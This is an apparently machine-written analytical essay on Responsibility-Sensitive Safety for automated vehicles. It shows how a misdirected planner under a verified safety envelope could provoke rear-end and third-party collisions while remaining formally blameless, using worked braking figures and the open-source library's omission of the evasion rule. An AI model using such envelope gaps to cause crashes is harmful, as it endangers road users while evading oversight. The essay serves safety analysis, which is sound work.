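# Provoked collisions that leave the automated vehicle formally not at fault

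## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety promises

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for automated vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model specifies the distance a vehicle must keep from others and what it must do when another vehicle is closer than that. Other cars can still crash into a vehicle that follows these rules, but the promise is that the vehicle will not be responsible for the crash under the model's own definition of responsibility.

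Responsibility-Sensitive Safety promises that an automated vehicle will not be to blame for a crash. A vehicle might keep that promise and still drive in ways that make crashes among the people around it more likely. How much it could raise that risk depends on its decision-making software and on what the rules allow that software to do.

### The planner and the safety envelope

An automated vehicle's software senses the surroundings, plans where and how fast to drive, and then controls the steering and brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the planner as a function that takes a description of the road and returns a command, such as the forward and sideways acceleration for the coming second. They frame planning as reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions earn a high score over time. The score can reward progress along the route, a comfortable ride or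 a good distance from other cars. Mobileye now trains planners by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

It is hard to prove that an automated vehicle's planner always obeys a safety rule. Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the vehicle's controller mixes numerical optimization with statistical machine learning, and that both are hard to verify. The usual solution is to leave the planner unverified and put a simple, verified layer, called the safety envelope, beneath it. The safety envelope overrides any command that would break fixed safety rules.

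*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) analyses a standard construction called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, here the planner, drives most of the time. A much simpler baseline controller puts safety first, for example by braking to a halt. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when a safety condition is about to fail, and switches back once the condition holds by a sufficient margin. The decision module and the baseline controller together form the envelope.

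The safety proof for the whole vehicle then needs no facts about the planner. While the condition holds, the baseline controller can still avoid a collision from the present state. The planner loses control when one of its commands is about to break the condition, so it never drives the vehicle into a state from which the baseline controller cannot recover. This is true whether the planner is a hand-written program or a neural network that nobody understands. Envelopes need not use RSS. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes SafetyNet, a rule-based fallback that alters a neural network's intended path when the path is physically infeasible, breaks traffic rules or is likely to cause a collision. But RSS suits the job well, and Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, promoted it for this use in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020),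 which recommends it as a check on the probabilistic decisions of a vehicle's AI.

The proof does not depend on how the planner works, so it holds whatever the planner's goal. It therefore covers a misdirected planner, one that pursues a harmful goal because of faulty training, bad instructions or tampering, provided the tampering has not also reached the envelope. Such a planner cannot make the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose safety rule is under discussion) do anything the rule forbids. But it can choose any action the rule permits, and some of these actions may help cause a provoked collision, which is one that the ego vehicle's conduct contributed to but for which another road user is responsible. If the ego vehicle makes no contact, the provoked collision is a third-party collision. There is no known published case of a planner deliberately provoking a collision, so the question is what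 the rule would allow.

Under RSS's technical definition, a road user is responsible for a collision if it broke the model's limits on acceleration and steering beforehand. Police, insurers and courts decide who is at fault, and their conclusion may differ from the one reached under RSS.

### From the duty of care to five rules

The 2017 paper starts from the claim that absolute safety is impossible. It defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action available, because it has nowhere to go if a neighbouring car steers into it. A ban on ever being in that position would keep the car off every highway with more than two lanes.

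Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not think statistics can show that an automated vehicle is safe enough. By their figures, an hour of human driving carries about a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and they assume society will want machines to do a thousand times better. Showing this by test driving would take some 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after a change to even one line of the planner's code. They also distrust simulators. A new planner might, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. A simulator that predicted the old planner's accident rate almost perfectly could miss this, because nobody had modelled how people react to the odd action. The researchers thus recognised from the start that a planner's conduct could lead other people to crash, but they raised this as an argument against simulation, not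 as a hazard for RSS to exclude.

Their alternative comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Its duty of care obliges people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. For a driver this cannot mean preparing for the very worst that everyone nearby might do, since nobody could then drive. Drivers assume a reasonable worst case instead, and RSS puts numbers on the assumption. The authors wanted a reading of the duty that agrees with human judgement and that engineers can verify, but they also wanted brisk driving. For that reason they rejected a stricter reading, on which a careful car never affects anyone else. Such a car could change lanes only into a gap so long that the traffic behind could carry on undisturbed, and in most places it would hold everybody up. RSS lets the ego vehicle impose on other drivers by design, within limits that formalize five common-sense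 rules:

1. *Do not hit a car from behind.* The follower must keep a distance that lets it stop in time.
2. *Do not cut in recklessly.* A car that moves sideways must leave its neighbours a safe lateral distance.
3. *Right of way is something others give.* A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is room to do so.
4. *Take care where the view is limited.* A vehicle must allow for road users it cannot see, up to a reasonable limit on their speed.
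5. *Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.* This can mean swerving across a lane line, as Mobileye explains it to the public, but in the formal model the duty arises only once the situation is already dangerous.

In Hasuo's logical account, these five principles remain informal, and the mathematics is in a set of safety rules, one for each driving scenario. Each rule combines a condition that the vehicle can check immediately from current positions and speeds with a proper response, a way of driving that avoids collision whenever it begins while the condition holds. Hasuo also makes explicit that the proof of safety may assume other vehicles respect the principles, and that in exchange the designer must show that the ego vehicle respects them, so that others can rely on it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Without the assumption, safety is often unachievable,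 as with the car boxed in on the highway.

### The safe distance

The simplest scenario is a single lane in which one car follows another. If the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the RSS safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; \rho\,\dfrac{v_r+u}{2} + \dfrac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \dfrac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right\}, \qquad u = v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$$

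Here $u$ is the speed the rear car reaches in the worst case, where it accelerates throughout its response time $\rho$. The first term after the zero is the distance it covers in that time, which is its average speed multiplied by $\rho$. The next term is its braking distance from speed $u$. The last is the distance the front car covers while braking to a halt, which reduces the safe distance. If the total is negative, the safe distance is zero. Four parameters remain to be set, and Hasuo quotes sample values for them from a calibration on recorded everyday driving.

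| Parameter | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Response time of the rear car | 0.3 s |
| $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ | Least braking the rear car must apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ | Hardest braking the model allows for in the front car | 8 m/s² |

If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front car brakes, it needs 56 metres to stop. The rear car covers about 9 metres before it brakes and 117 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds of travel, slightly more than the two-second rule that Mobileye gives as the human equivalent.

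The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. If it brakes harder, the rear car may hit it. A higher value covers more cases but requires a longer gap. With no upper limit, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and the 70 metres would grow to 126. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. The formula is cautious in other respects. *ScenePilot* (2026), which uses RSS distances to generate test scenarios, notes that they can overestimate the distance required in near misses, because they include a full response time and assume only modest braking.

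A similar formula gives the minimum sideways distance between neighbouring cars. This distance must leave a small margin between them even if they accelerate towards each other for the response time and only then brake their sideways motion.

### Proper response and the proof

A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and lateral distances between two cars are both unsafe. The danger threshold is the moment the current danger began. The remedy depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the longitudinal distance, the car behind must brake, and if it was the lateral distance, the cars must stop moving towards each other. These limits on acceleration and steering are called the proper response.

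In a single lane, the rules let the rear car do as it likes during the response time, as long as it doesn't exceed the maximum acceleration. After that, it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the danger lasts. The front car may slow down as it likes, as long as it doesn't brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

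The proof that a compliant rear car never hits the car in front is by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance, so the gap must become unsafe before the cars can touch. At the moment it does, the gap still equals the safe distance, which is defined as just enough for the rear car to accelerate through its response time, brake at the minimum rate and stop behind a front car that is braking as hard as the model allows. The rear car then makes that response or a stronger one, so the unsafe period ends without contact, either because the gap is safe again or because the rear car has stopped and waits until it is. In both cases the cars return to a safe distance, and the same argument applies to every later unsafe period.

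Besides the pen-and-paper sketch, *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves this result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof shows that one condition holds from each step to the next: under its minimum braking, the rear car would stop no farther along the lane than the front car would under its maximum braking. This proof covers motion along the lane. The 2017 paper extends the definitions to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and repeats the inductive argument for them by hand.

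The argument stays manageable because the ego vehicle works out its response to each of the other cars separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This works only if the limits never conflict. RSS therefore does not require the front car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding this duty and show that the car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead at once.

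### No responsibility and no collisions

RSS yields one result about a single vehicle and another about traffic as a whole, and discussions of the model easily run them together.

A vehicle that has complied with the proper-response limits is not responsible for a collision, whatever anyone else did. This is true by definition, given how the model defines "responsible", but the proofs also establish when collisions can happen. A compliant rear car does not run into the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than the model allows and does not reverse. Where nothing blocks the view, two road users can collide only if at least one of them broke the limits, so when a compliant vehicle is in a crash, the other party is responsible. Blocked views complicate this. The 2017 paper describes a car that swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, which the following driver then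 hits. That driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The swerving car broke the limits but was not in the crash, and the paper acknowledges that responsibility is then unclear.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, no collisions can occur if all road users, including pedestrians, follow the proper-response rules, which also cover hidden areas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this corollary "utopia", and it concerns crashes, not blame.

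Ordinary traffic does not meet that condition. According to the 2017 paper, people driving at 30 metres per second commonly stay much closer than 45 metres to the car in front, whereas the sample values above call for 70. Weast also acknowledges that human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of stopping. Among such drivers, the single-vehicle result still means that the ego vehicle is not at fault, but the utopia result no longer rules out collisions. Weast's discussion of sensor errors shows how easily an argument can move from one result to the other. A sensor that reports an object where there is none may make the vehicle brake or swerve for no reason. He regards this as uncomfortable but not as a cause of crashes, "so long as other drivers are maintaining safe distances". His claim depends on that condition, which, by his own description, human drivers often fail to meet.

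Hasuo is more careful and considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to prevent all accidents, because other drivers may not follow it. He thinks it is useful after a crash for identifying who broke the contract. RSS also gives manufacturers a clearer limit to their liability. His responsibility argument, unlike his safety theorem, is explicitly informal, because the five principles have no exact definition to prove it against.

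The proofs also assume that the vehicle perceives the road correctly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that if the sensors miss a car ahead, compliance with the first rule is no longer certain. A misdirected planner could provoke a collision without such an error, while following all the rules.

### Present use

According to Mobileye's 10-K, RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system already on the road that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching. Zeekr, Polestar and other car brands had received more than 350,000 SuperVision systems by the end of 2025. (Mobileye's larger figure of 230 million vehicles counts those with its chips, whether or not they use RSS.) The company also plans to use RSS in Surround ADAS, a cheaper assistance system; Chauffeur, which will let the driver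 look away; and Drive, which is for vehicles with no driver.

The problem is most serious with Drive, because nobody at the wheel could correct a bad planner. Mobileye reported in January 2026 that Volkswagen, which is building vehicles around the system, aimed to offer commercial robotaxi services in six cities by the end of 2027 and to run more than 100,000 self-driving vehicles by the end of 2033. Mobileye aimed to begin removing safety drivers in 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company will also launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027.

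The main standard linked to RSS is IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published in 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. Developers can meet the standard without using RSS. The scope statement on the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*) excludes perception errors and disclaims any guarantee of overall safety. IEEE's status report (2026) lists a guide to applying the standard, published in April 2025, and a May 2026 amendment that covers more scenarios and road users.

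Mobileye says in its 10-K that RSS inspired this standard and describes the working group as one "that we lead". The claim to lead the group does not match the status report. In May 2026, the interim chair had a Waymo address, the secretary had a Zoox address, and Mobileye was not among the eight voting companies.

There is less evidence of RSS in regulation. In January 2022 IEEE (2022) counted only two regulatory assumptions of the kind RSS needs. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a system assume that vehicles in front slow down at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, the German figure would lengthen the safe distance from 70 to 81 metres. Neither assumption amounts to adopting RSS. Mobileye says that a 2019 standard of the China ITS Industry Alliance takes its definitions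 of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. According to the 10-K, international bodies also use RSS, but in standards they are still developing.

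## Which collisions the guarantee leaves open

An RSS envelope keeps a misdirected planner from causing collisions for which the ego vehicle would be responsible. Other collisions can still follow from the way the vehicle drives. To see which, let $\pi$ stand for the planner and $H(\pi)$ for the expected injury and damage, per hour of driving, from collisions that involve the ego vehicle or that its conduct helps bring about. This harm has three parts:

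$$H(\pi)=H_{\text{resp}}(\pi)+H_{\text{hit}}(\pi)+H_{\text{third}}(\pi)$$

$H_{\text{resp}}$ is the harm from collisions for which the ego vehicle is responsible under RSS, alone or jointly. $H_{\text{hit}}$ is the harm from collisions that it is in but that only others are responsible for. $H_{\text{third}}$ is the harm from third-party collisions, where the ego vehicle contributes to a crash without being in it.

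If the envelope works and the model's assumptions hold, $H_{\text{resp}}$ is zero for every planner. RSS does not limit $H_{\text{hit}}$ or $H_{\text{third}}$. Both would be zero if everyone else complied too, by the utopia result, so their size depends on how other people drive and how the planner treats them. A harm bound, which is an upper limit on expected injury and damage regardless of blame, would have to cap the whole sum.

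The planner has some influence over $H_{\text{hit}}$ even when it provokes nobody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, whether it was travelling at 30 km/h or 50 km/h. The collision would do much less damage at 30 km/h.

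Blame rules can take severity into account. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the model to a catalogue of crash situations from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and includes a rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle. The car avoids blame only if it does not accelerate once the pedestrian is visible, brakes until it stops or hits the pedestrian, and has a lower average speed than the pedestrian over that time. A car that meets these conditions is moving slowly at impact, so the test for blame also limits the injury. The rules for one car following another contain no condition that limits impact speed in this way.

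### Braking in front of a close follower

Under Definition 4 of the 2017 paper, the only limit on how a front car may slow down is $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. For the four scenarios in the NHTSA catalogue where a car runs into the one ahead, Mobileye says the front car "has the liberty to brake up to the maximum braking force" and blames the rear car for the collision. The definition depends on positions, speeds and accelerations, not on the reason for braking.

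An example shows how much this liberty can matter. Suppose all cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry, level road, with a response time of 1 second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The minimum and maximum braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s², as in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which takes them from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. The safe distance is then 78 metres, which is 26 metres for the response time plus 91 metres for the rear car's braking, minus 39 metres for the front car's braking.

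A human driver is 30 metres, or 1.2 seconds, behind the ego vehicle. According to the 2017 paper, gaps below 1.5 seconds are common on highways. The driver is attentive, reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², harder than RSS requires. The driver's car travels 25 metres before braking and another 52 metres before stopping. Whether the 30-metre gap is enough to avoid a collision depends on what the ego vehicle does.

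| Braking by the ego vehicle | Gap the follower needs | Outcome at a gap of 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3 m | No contact |
| 6 m/s² | 25 m | Follower stops 5 m short |
| 8 m/s² | 38 m | Follower hits the stationary ego vehicle at 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 10 m/s² (above the limit in this example) | 46 m | Follower hits it at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) |

Under RSS, the human is responsible for the crash that occurs when the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², because the gap was already shorter than 78 metres before the ego vehicle braked and the human should have been slowing down to lengthen it. The ego vehicle's braking determined whether the danger turned into a crash, although the ego vehicle did not create that danger. A planner that brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason complies with Definition 4 as fully as one that brakes at 3 m/s².

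The last row shows that raising $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ has opposing effects. A following car must assume that the car ahead may brake this hard, so a higher value makes it keep a longer distance. The same value limits how hard the car in front may brake, so raising it also permits harder braking. If a regulator raised the limit from 8 to 10 m/s², the ego vehicle would have to stay 86 metres behind the next car instead of 78, but it could also do more damage to anyone who kept following it at 30 metres.

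In Remark 1, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a duty to speed up for the driver behind, because it could conflict with braking for a car ahead. A gentler duty, such as a lower cap on braking when someone is close behind, could cause the same conflict. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, whereas a duty towards the rear sets a lower limit. The present lower limit, a ban on braking harder than 8 m/s², is compatible with a requirement to brake at 4 m/s² or more, but a ban on braking harder than 3 m/s² would not be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that resolving such contradictions means considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a planner built on an extended RSS, cites work on this problem under the name of the "dilemma" of RSS in mixed traffic.

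The argument in Remark 1 is sound, but it rules out only a duty that always applies. If the duty were suspended whenever a car ahead required harder braking, the proof about cars ahead would still hold. Such a duty would forbid the pointless stop in the example, though it would not guarantee the follower's safety.

Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to any braking profile and proposes one that limits how abruptly the braking force changes, which should make the car easier for followers to react to. But this change only governs how the car responds to danger in front of it, so a planner could still brake hard when there is no such danger. The paper also proposes preventive braking for human-driven cars and estimates that it could eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming the system fails in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations. It would be much harder to provoke a collision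 with a follower that had this system.

### Crashes between other cars

Now suppose the first follower keeps 50 metres behind the ego vehicle, the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend. A second car follows 20 metres behind the first and starts to brake 1 second after it. Both followers brake at 6 m/s². When the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the first follower stops with 12 metres to spare. The second would need a 25-metre gap to avoid a collision but has only 20, so it hits the first with a speed difference of 6 m/s (22 km/h), and neither car touches the ego vehicle.

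If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s², the first follower could have slowed down just as gently, and the second would have come no closer than 17 metres. The example depends on how the driver in the middle reacts, since braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped that car in time and left enough room for the car behind. But a driver who sees the car ahead make an emergency stop cannot be expected to brake within such a narrow range.

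RSS holds the second follower responsible, perhaps together with the first, who was also inside the 78 metres. It assigns no responsibility to the ego vehicle. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates RSS in stricter logic and defines responsibility as a relation between two cars that collide. Under that definition, a car that stays out of the collision cannot be responsible, whatever it did beforehand.

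In their restatement, Roohi and colleagues call the guarantee of blamelessness obvious, and point out that a rule that never blamed anyone would also satisfy it, even if it prevented no accidents. The guarantee means something only if every accident has at least one responsible party. The 2017 paper argues by hand that this is so, but Roohi and colleagues leave it as an open problem once they add realistic delays in what each car knows about the others. They also argue informally that cars using the original safe distance with delayed measurements would crash even if all of them followed the rules.

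Some provoked crashes fall outside the model. If a driver swerves to avoid the ego vehicle and hits a tree, the crash involves only that driver's car. Mobileye excludes collisions with stationary objects and losses of control from its analysis because RSS covers only encounters between road users.

### The late swerve

The 2017 paper's late-swerve case is a third-party collision. A car that has broken the limits dodges a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the driver behind hits the stationary vehicle, perhaps because a car alongside leaves no room to swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave unclear who is responsible for the crash.

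The paper's rules for blocked views do not remove the doubt. Definition 26 forbids a vehicle from causing an "unreasonable situation" of the kind in Definition 24, where a hidden road user moves at an unreasonable speed. It does not forbid causing the kind in Definition 25, which can arise only if somebody has already broken the proper-response limits. The paper gives the late swerve as an example of Definition 25.

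With the parameters of the worked example, a car that obeyed the rules could not do the same thing to an attentive driver behind it. At 25 m/s, the car must either have moved aside by the time it is 117 metres from a stationary vehicle or start braking within a second of reaching that distance. If it moves aside at 117 metres, a driver 30 metres behind sees the obstacle 147 metres away and needs only 77 metres to stop. If it instead brakes at 4 m/s² and moves aside late, the driver behind has also been slowing down, and the obstacle is beyond the point where the car would have stopped. The rules on conduct therefore protect third parties here, even though the rules on blame do not assign responsibility when someone breaks the rules on conduct.

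This protection depends on how close to the obstacle the rules let a car get. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, extends RSS so that swerving into the next lane counts as a valid response alongside braking. A vehicle can then follow the car ahead more closely and still be safe itself. This doesn't help the driver 30 metres behind, who needs to see the obstacle from 77 metres away, so the car in front must be out of the way by the time it is 47 metres from the obstacle. If a version of RSS allowed a later swerve, the car in front could comply with the rules and still leave the driver behind too little distance to avoid the obstacle.

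*Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) mentions an idea called "blame transitivity" that might deal with such cases. The agent that started a chain of events would be responsible for all the collisions in it. Shashua, then Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of RSS, raises the idea while discussing a different question, whether a car may cause a minor collision to escape a worse one, and says that Mobileye chose to leave it out of the model. Blame transitivity would make the car that swerved late responsible. It would settle less in the braking example, because someone would still have to decide whether the chain began with the driver who followed too closely or with the car that braked.

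### Merging and odd behaviour

RSS also gives a planner freedom at junctions, where a car without right of way may enter a priority road if the approaching driver has enough distance to stop. If that driver fails to brake and hits the car, RSS puts all the blame on the driver. Mobileye accepts that people would often put part of the blame on the car that took the right of way. It replies that RSS never clears an automated vehicle that people would blame, because the vehicle will not insist on its own priority. This answers the objection when the automated vehicle is on the priority road, but not when it enters from the side, where according to the same passage it can merge "in an assertive, yet safe, manner".

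A compliant merge leaves the following driver more room than the close follower had in the braking example. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into a lane 78 metres ahead of a car at the same speed and then brakes at 8 m/s². A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² can take up to 2.6 seconds to react and still stop in time. Drivers who are distracted, or who panic and do something other than brake, would still hit the ego vehicle.

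In Shashua's example of the second sort, an aggressive merge makes the car behind brake and swerve into another lane, where it causes a collision. He uses this to illustrate a "butterfly effect", in which a seemingly innocent action leads through a chain of others to a catastrophe, and he says one must prove that a safety model does not suffer from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an innocent action that leads to an accident that is the agent's own fault, and their inductive proof excludes only this narrower effect. If the ego vehicle merged at a safe distance and the driver behind swerved into someone else, that driver broke the lateral limits, so the proof is not violated even though the crash Shashua describes still happened.

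The guarantee can also leave open collisions caused by an odd action that confuses human drivers, an example the 2017 paper uses to argue against simulators. The paper gives the action a probability of $10^{-8}$ and requires a simulator accurate to within $10^{-9}$, a tenth of that probability. RSS would not necessarily count the resulting accident against the automated vehicle. If the odd action was within the limits and the confused driver was not, the accident adds to $H_{\text{hit}}$ or $H_{\text{third}}$ and leaves $H_{\text{resp}}$ at zero. In the 2017 paper, this is a rare and unintended result of the design, but a misdirected planner might behave oddly much more often, because it could learn which actions confuse people.

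### What rule 5 would forbid

The best defence of RSS against all this is its fifth rule, which says that a vehicle must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalize it in three definitions:

- Definition 11 is a simple forecast of the other car. It keeps its present acceleration or, if it is braking, goes on braking until it stops.
- Definition 12 describes an evasive manoeuvre. This is a path that avoids the other car if the forecast is right, and that ends with the two cars no longer in a dangerous situation. The manoeuvre is legal if it respects the model's acceleration limits and begins in a way that is consistent with the proper response to every other road user.
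- Definition 13 creates the duty. If the situation is dangerous, the other car has broken its proper-response limits and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the ego vehicle must carry one out.

Read strictly, these definitions require the ego vehicle to evade before anyone brakes, because the driver 30 metres behind is already dangerously close and has broken the limits by not slowing down. The ego vehicle could change lanes or accelerate. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would restore a safe distance in 4.2 seconds, by which time the ego vehicle would be travelling at 33 m/s (120 km/h). Hard braking does not count as evasion, because the follower is forecast to continue at 25 m/s and hit the ego vehicle from behind. The strict reading therefore forbids a pointless emergency stop whenever the road ahead or the next lane is free. It also restores the duty towards the rear that Remark 1 rejected, but without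 contradictions, because the manoeuvre must first respect the limits owed to everyone else.

The authors probably did not intend the strict reading. They do write that a car should not remain in a dangerous situation for long, even if no collision is coming, and should plan its way out. But when Mobileye applies the model to cars that run into the one ahead, it mentions only that the front car is free to brake, not that it has any duty to evade. The document's examples of "minimal evasive effort" concern a car that reacts when another cuts in or drifts out of its lane. The strict reading would also be awkward in practice, because people follow closely so often that the ego vehicle would spend much of its time trying to get away from them, sometimes above the speed limit.

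Even the strict reading leaves several gaps, one of which involves traffic ahead. If the ego vehicle has to brake at 4 m/s² for the car in front and the neighbouring lanes are full, it may have no legal evasive manoeuvre. The duty then disappears, although the follower still needs the ego vehicle to brake no harder than necessary. In the example, the follower would come 6 metres closer but stay clear if the ego vehicle braked at 4 m/s². Definition 13 does not prevent the planner from braking at 8 m/s² instead, which would cause a crash.

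The guarantee also leaves open collisions between third parties. Suppose the first follower in the three-car example is 80 metres behind the ego vehicle, which is a safe distance. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the first follower responds by braking at 6 m/s², and the last car, 20 metres behind the first follower, hits it as before. Definition 13 applies to the ego vehicle and one other car at a time, and both drivers responded properly to the ego vehicle. The last driver broke the limits only towards the first follower. Rule 5 permits the ego vehicle's stop on any reading.

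The rule also does not apply when no situation is dangerous in the technical sense. RSS has no general minimum speed, so a vehicle may crawl or stop in a fast lane while everyone behind it is still at a safe distance. Drivers who swerve around it may hit each other. Vehicles hidden from view are a partial exception, because Definition 24 allows a lower speed limit as well as an upper one, and Definition 26 forbids a vehicle to cause the situations it describes. Whether that would stop a planner from halting just beyond a bend depends on the value chosen for the lower limit.

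### The open-source library

Software that implements RSS may omit rule 5. Intel released a C++ library that checks a vehicle's situation against RSS and returns limits on its acceleration. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib*, Baidu has integrated the library into its open automated driving platform, Apollo, and researchers can use it with the driving simulator CARLA. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, which explains how the code follows the paper, states that the library does not implement Definitions 11 to 13. The library does not predict what other cars will do or map the free space around the vehicle, so it cannot determine whether an evasive manoeuvre would work. It also omits the rules for blocked views.

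If another car follows the ego vehicle too closely, the library does not limit the ego vehicle's longitudinal motion in response. The effect is more serious at junctions, where the library does not make an ego vehicle with priority brake for a car without priority that could have stopped but drives on. In the formal model, the duty to brake comes from rule 5, and Intel acknowledges that the library cannot handle such behaviour without that rule.

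Intel adds that the library will not prevent the planner from initiating an evasive manoeuvre that stays within the other limits. Leaving evasion to the planner is sensible if the planner is directed at avoiding crashes, but a misdirected planner will not evade, and no other component has the duty to do so.

The library is limited evidence about vehicles on the road, since Mobileye's own software may do more. But it shows that engineers can build an envelope from the RSS definitions, accurately call it RSS, and still leave out the rule that might keep a planner from provoking collisions.

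### Physical conditions that break the assumptions

$H_{\text{resp}}$ has been zero so far, but it too depends on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which came from a project that Intel supported, found that the safe-distance formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has the better brakes, the cars can touch while both are still moving, even though the rear car would in theory stop farther back. The first row of the table above is a small example. When the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², comparing stopping points suggests that the follower needs no gap, but the follower closes by 3 metres before it becomes the slower car. The paper adds a term to the formula to cover such cases.

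A better formula cannot fix most of the conditions they discuss. The car ahead may slow down faster than the model allows, because its owner has fitted better tyres or because it hits a fallen boulder. The ego vehicle may brake worse than expected if its brakes are hot or wet. On a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend turning uses part of the tyres' grip. Two cars can also meet different surfaces on the same stretch of road, for example when the first brakes on cleared tyre tracks and the second brakes slightly to one side, on ice.

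Koopman and colleagues warn that changes in the surroundings can put a vehicle in an unsafe situation even when every vehicle has followed the rules. In their most extreme example, the ego vehicle drives down into an icy valley, far behind another car. The other car slides through the bottom and up the far side, then slides back down into the ego vehicle. Both the utopia result and the single-vehicle guarantee fail in such a case.

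Setting the parameters for the worst conditions produces very long safe distances. For two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of about 40 metres if both have good brakes and grip. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car may be on ice while the front car has excellent grip. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow segments, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately for each. The proof then holds if the vehicle has correctly identified the segment it is in, but there is still some probability that it has not.

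A planner has some control over this probability, since it chooses the speed, the lane and perhaps the route. An envelope that checks commands against the wrong friction value will let some unsafe ones through. A misdirected planner could therefore increase even $H_{\text{resp}}$ by taking the vehicle into conditions where the envelope's figures are least reliable, without breaking any limit the envelope enforces.

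### Mobileye's reply on liability

Soon after Mobileye published RSS, critics suggested that its purpose was to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that RSS tries to formalize all of it. He pointed out that RSS forbids a vehicle with a green light to drive into one blocking the junction, and allows a vehicle to break traffic law to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line.

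These points show that RSS requires more than obeying traffic law, but both concern collisions that the ego vehicle itself is about to have. Neither limits what that vehicle may lead others to do. Mobileye's measure of success has the same focus. The company expects vehicles with RSS to be *responsible* for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human drivers, which is a forecast about $H_{\text{resp}}$. The critics' question about motives is less important here than which collisions are counted in the model.

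Shashua also argued that to criticize RSS, one would need to find an accident in which its verdict disagrees with common sense, and Mobileye had found none in the 37 scenarios of the NHTSA catalogue, which cover 99.4% of the crashes studied. But the catalogue classifies crashes by how the vehicles were moving, so "lead vehicle decelerating" covers both a driver who brakes for a child and one who brakes in order to be hit. RSS gives the same verdict on both, provided that neither exceeds the braking limit, while most people would surely blame the driver who meant to cause the crash. The pointless emergency stop is therefore a candidate for the counterexample Shashua asked for. He expected further scenarios to turn up, and wrote that Mobileye would match them to RSS and update the model if necessary.

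## Formal guarantees that also protect other road users

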